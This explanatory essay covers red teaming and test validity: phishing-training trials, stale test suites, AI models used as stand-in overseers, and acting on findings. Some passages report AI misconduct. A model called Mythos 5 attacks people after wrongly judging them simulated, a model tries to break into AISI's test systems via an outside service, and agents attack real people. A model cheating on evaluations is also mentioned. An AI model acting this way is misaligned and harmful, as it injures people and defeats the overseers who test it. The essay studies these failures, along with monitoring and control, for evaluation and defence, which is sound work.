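Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes reruns of AISI's July test in simulated copies. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results. The paper recommends treating such behaviour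 as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluators should therefore count failures in full and give less weight to passes on tests that were easy to recognise.

A model can also score well by cheating, because a task counts as solved if the cheating succeeds and nobody notices. AISI uses an automated monitor to count models' attempts to cheat in its evaluations, and treats the count as a minimum because the monitor may miss some. In one evaluation, which a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems.

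### Suites that go stale

A test suite predicts performance less well once defenders have tuned the system to its cases. Suppose the payment company's layers stop 60 of 100 fraudulent invoices in January. The engineers add a rule for each miss, and by June the layers stop 96 of the same 100. The red team then writes 50 new invoices of the same types and difficulty, and the layers stop 31 of them, or 62%. Most of the apparent progress came from tuning the system to the original 100 invoices. With 50 new cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 74%, so the layers may have improved somewhat, but 96% is far too high an estimate.

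The company should keep the old cases, which show whether a repaired fault has come back, and report the new ones separately. It also needs material that nobody wrote for a test. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI checks its internal monitoring with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red teaming and audits of current traffic. Current traffic can contain behaviour that the test writers never imagined.

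Scores from different exercises are also hard to compare if the difficulty changes. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent hospital staff ten simulated phishing emails. The share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.8% to 30.8%. Even two emails about staff benefits had very different click rates, 7.6% for one on enrolment and 30.8% for one on vacation policy. An organisation that sent the vacation email in spring and the enrolment email in autumn could report a three-quarters fall in clicks even if staff had learned nothing.

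Rating the difficulty of test emails beforehand is useful for comparing campaigns. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) used the Phish Scale from NIST, the US standards institute. The scale rates an email by how many warning signs it contains and how well its subject fits the recipient's work. Employees of a financial technology firm clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones. The rating explained less than 1% of the variation between individual responses, so it isn't useful for predicting who will click. The payment company could rate its false invoices in a similar way.

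### Predicting what a person will do next

An employee who passes one exercise may fail the next. In the first month of the hospital study, 9.7% of staff clicked on the test email. After eight monthly emails, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds of people who first clicked on the eighth.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 phishing campaigns among 19,341 employees of an American university. Of those who clicked on one simulated email, 20% clicked on the next one they received, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Because most people don't click on any given email, the earlier non-clickers would still account for roughly three-quarters of the next round's clicks, so retraining only the people who click would miss most of those who click next.

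Reporting was more consistent. Of the employees who reported one email as suspicious, 43% reported the next, compared with 4% of those who did not. Reports are probably more useful than clicks for predicting who will report a real attack.

Results from volunteers may not apply to trained staff. An approver knows the suppliers and the usual amounts, so a test on students may underestimate the approver's skill. But volunteers have set time aside for the experiment and may pay more attention than someone with a full inbox. In one laboratory study that Ho and colleagues cite, volunteers spent 15 minutes on phishing training, whereas more than half of the training sessions at the hospital ended within ten seconds.

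Many early successes of phishing training come from small experiments. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists one with 36 participants and another with 40, and both found an improvement. Such experiments measure the effect of training on people who take part in it, which may be much larger than the effect on staff who close the training page.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

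Testing people is slow and expensive, so a company might try its test cases on AI models first. The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how such stand-ins can behave. Five AI models acted as overseers and judged correct and flawed restaurant recommendations from another AI. The researchers varied the explanation the overseers saw of how the other AI had reached its answer: none, a short summary, a walk through every requirement, or the same walk with an added claim to have double-checked one requirement. In the flawed recommendations, the AI claimed to have double-checked the requirement that its recommendation broke.

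The more elaborate accounts did not make the overseers miss errors, but the overseers rejected 60% of correct recommendations with the most elaborate account, up from 39% with no account. The effect depended on the model and on whether each restaurant review was labeled with the restaurant's name.

| AI overseer | False alarms with no account | False alarms with the most elaborate account | The same account, with labelled reviews |
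|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% | – |

Length alone doesn't explain the rise in false alarms, because the longest account did not always cause the most. Even with labels, more detailed accounts led the first three models to reject more correct work. In many of these cases, the overseer rejected a recommendation because no review explicitly confirmed that it met a particular requirement.

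Stand-ins like these can find faults in the test itself. The overseers complained that they couldn't match reviews to restaurants because of a real defect in the display, which would hinder people too. The payment company could run draft test cases past several models and fix the ones with missing or contradictory information before asking its approvers to review them. If the company uses an AI model as its monitor, testing that model measures the monitor directly.

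But the models' catch rate can't be used as an estimate for people. The models caught nearly every error that the evidence on the screen revealed, whereas most players of the online permission game approved a malicious script whose contents were in front of them. Explanations may even have the opposite effect on people. People who checked an agent's web searches often accepted a wrong answer because the plan looked sensible. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, and Chen and colleagues tested no people, so they describe the parallel with human overseers as only conceptual. Tests on models also leave out fatigue, pressure from an impatient director and the memory of a year without fraud, unless the testers try to imitate these in text.

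The 4,551 judgements the study analysed came from five models and 19 tasks, so their number can give a false impression of certainty. When the researchers repeated a case, each Opus model changed its verdict only about 1% of the time. A thousand runs of one such model therefore reveal little about how a thousand people would differ.

A company that wants to use models as stand-ins for approvers should first test both groups on the same drafts with two versions of the screen. If both groups do better with the same version in several such comparisons, the models may be good enough to weed out poor designs. The company still has to test approvers to measure their hit rate and criterion.

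### From a finding to a fix

A test leads to improvement only if someone acts on the result. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to record each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused new problems. Without this, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They also want organisations to discuss problems without blame, but don't expect them to fix every risk they find.

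In an invented exercise, ten approvers at the payment company each see ten drafts with a changed account number, and together they release 40 of the 100. The first step is to rate the severity of this weakness. If two such frauds of €8,400 each reach the approvers every month, a 40% miss rate would cost about €81,000 a year. This weakness is therefore far more urgent than one that occasionally lets through a duplicate €50 invoice.

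Next, the company works out which layer failed. The approvers released the payments, but the drafts reached them because no permission rule holds a payment when the supplier's account has changed. Such a rule might prevent most of the losses whatever the approvers do. It would also delay genuine payments, so the company has to count how often suppliers really change accounts.

The remaining question is whether to retrain people or redesign their task. In this example, the approver never opened the supplier register in 55 of the 100 decisions. Those 55 included 38 of the 40 misses, though an incident form might list all 40 as operator error. Approvers opened the register in 36 of the 50 decisions made with fewer than 20 drafts waiting, but in only 9 of the 50 made with more than 20 waiting. People who saw the registered account nearly always caught the fraud, and the length of the queue strongly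 affected whether they looked.

The company should try showing both account numbers side by side and shortening the queue. It can't yet be sure this will work, because some approvers may have opened the register only when something already seemed wrong.

If a manager retrains whoever missed the most drafts, that person may do better next time even if the training has no effect. Suppose ten approvers each review ten drafts and are equally good, each with a 40% chance of missing any draft. There is about an 84% chance that at least one of them will miss six or more. That person's expected number of misses next time is four, so they will probably improve without training, and a manager who had retrained them would wrongly credit the training.

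Retraining makes more sense when one person keeps doing worse than colleagues under the same conditions, or when the task needs a skill that no screen can supply, such as recognising a forged delivery note.

For the retest, the company should use new drafts and randomly assign approvers to the old or the new screen. The drafts should include genuine account changes, to see whether false alarms rise. They should also include other kinds of fraud, because two highlighted account numbers may distract approvers from a misspelt supplier name. If the new screen works, the company should add the original ten drafts to its permanent test suite. Rerunning them would reveal whether a later software update had moved the registered account off the screen again.

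AISI responded in a similar way after its agents attacked real people in July 2026. It changed its working arrangements for internet access, monitoring and test design, and did not rely on telling staff to be more careful.

### The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health

The largest body of evidence on whether drills change behaviour concerns phishing. A simulated phishing campaign works much like a covert test. Staff receive a harmless imitation of a fraudulent email, and those who click its link usually see a page of advice.

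Ho and colleagues tested phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, in 2023. They randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups of about 3,950 and sent everyone one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. People in the control group who clicked saw an error page that didn't mention phishing. In the other four groups, people who clicked saw either a static page of tips or an interactive exercise with questions, in either a general version or one adapted to the email they had just clicked on.

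Training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%), an effect unlikely to be due to chance. The average click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups. The choice of email affected click rates far more than training did.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
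| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Two features of the design probably make training look weaker than it could be. Only people who clicked saw the lesson, so the average includes many employees who never saw it. The error page may also have taught the control group something. The 1.7 points are still a fair measure of what the whole programme achieved, because ordinary phishing programmes also teach only the people who click.

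Most of those people hardly looked at the lesson, and they formally completed 24% of the sessions. In the interactive groups, the odds of a later click were 19% lower for employees who had completed a session than for those who had not. The employees who completed one may simply have been more conscientious. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, since people who completed a static session had no such advantage. But finishing the static page took one click at the bottom, while finishing the interactive exercise meant answering every question, so the exercise may have filtered out more of the careless people.

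People had 18.5% higher odds of clicking for each additional static session they completed. This too could be a selection effect, since only people who keep clicking can complete several sessions.

The hospital's mandatory annual security course made no detectable difference either. Employees who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last completed it more than a year earlier.

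### Other trials of phishing drills

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier trial by Daniele Lain and colleagues, followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found signs of harm from training. In the group offered training after a click, 801 people fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without training. Some employees may have misread the training page as a sign that the company had protected them from a real attack. Ho and colleagues report that, in a later experiment by Lain's group, training reduced clicks slightly, but no more than emails warning people about the consequences of failing again. Most of the benefit of training may therefore come from the reminder it provides.

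Rozema and Davis compared lectures with lectures plus interactive exercises among 12,511 employees. Neither had a significant effect on clicks or reports, but the untrained group had only 462 people. With a click rate of around 10%, chance alone could move that group's rate by almost three percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the hospital's.

In the same study, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked on it in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group. Training didn't improve this, but a security team that acts on the first report could protect everyone else. The payment company could get similar protection if one approver's report immediately froze similar drafts in the other queues.

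The university data suggest why some lessons backfire. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking on one email, and seeing the lesson that followed, raised the chance of clicking on the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, after adjusting for lasting differences between people. The increase was larger when the two emails used similar tricks. It largely disappeared when the lesson page explained the emotion or mental shortcut that the email had exploited, or urged people to report such emails. People who engaged with the page were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it, perhaps because they had learned that a click has no consequences. The estimates come from company-style records, not a randomised trial. Each email also had its own page, so some of the differences between pages may be due to the emails.

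### Evidence that training can work

Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* covers 142 papers, most of which report positive effects. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combines 69 studies using Cohen's d, the difference between trained and untrained people in standard deviations (a different measure from the d′ used for sensitivity). Training had a large effect on knowledge and attitudes (1.02). Its effect on behaviour was 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be substantial or nil. A company that checks its training with a quiz will therefore probably overestimate how much the training changes what its staff do.

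Few studies measure actual incidents. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations, in which those that spent more time on security training tended to have fewer incidents. Organisations that invest in training may also invest in better software, so the training may not be the cause.

Simulator training in medicine has a better record. A 2011 review by David Cook and colleagues combined 609 studies and found average effect sizes of about 1.2 for knowledge, 0.8 for behaviour with real patients and 0.5 for the patients' results. The effects were smaller in practice than in the classroom, as they are in cybersecurity, but patients still benefited.

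At Southmead Hospital in Bristol, maternity staff practised on a mannequin for shoulder dystocia, a rare emergency in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. The share of affected babies who were injured fell from 9.3% before the training to 2.3% afterwards. The study had no control group, so other changes in care may have contributed. Not every hospital that tried similar training had the same success.

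All the maternity staff physically practised the exact actions they would need, whereas the phishing lessons reached only the people who had failed, and most of them closed the page. If this explains the different results, having every approver practise freezing the queue in the simulator should help the payment company more than showing a page of tips after a missed draft. Practice may help less with recognising a new kind of fraud, which is harder to learn by heart than the procedure for freezing a queue.

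### Is AI red teaming too narrow?

Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red teams for starting too late and looking mostly at the model. They argue that red teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone acted on it, but that AI companies mostly use it to attack a model they have already built.

Majumdar and colleagues' alternative covers seven stages in the life of a system: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Retirement is easy to forget. When the payment company replaces its agent, the old one's login may still work, and approvers may assume that the new agent checks everything the old one did. Majumdar and colleagues also want a fault in the model to prompt a review of the whole process, and a problem in the process to determine what the model's testers try next. Because many organisations use the same models, they propose shared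 channels for reporting flaws, as in cybersecurity.

The phishing trials lend some support to testing the whole system. Ho and colleagues conclude that the hospital would probably gain more from technical protection than from training, for example from hardware keys for logging in or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. A programme that tests and trains only the staff would leave out these protections, much as a test of the model alone leaves out the approver.

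Practice has also moved in the direction they recommend. OpenAI uses simulated attacks to test its internal monitoring, whose layers run from probes that read signals inside the model, through AI reviewers and investigators, to a human response. Guides to testing agents now also cover alerts, permissions and reviewers.

A developer could still defend concentrating on models because it can't visit every customer's finance department, while one repair to the model protects all of them. Tests of a model are also cheaper to repeat and easier to compare. Majumdar and colleagues describe the two levels of testing as complementary.

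Focusing on the surrounding system can also hide a fault in the model. AISI closed the open internet connection that its agents had misused, but this did not change Mythos 5, which kept attacking in the simulated copies of the test. Another organisation that gave the same model an open connection would face the same danger.

Majumdar and colleagues also concede that departments that rarely work together would have to coordinate, that software for tracing faults across a whole system still needs to be developed, and that methods from cybersecurity may not suit AI models, whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. A direct comparison would help to show how much the wider approach adds. Two equally skilled teams could spend the same number of days testing the payment company, one attacking only the model and the other the whole process. For each team, the company could then count the serious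 faults that were found and fixed.
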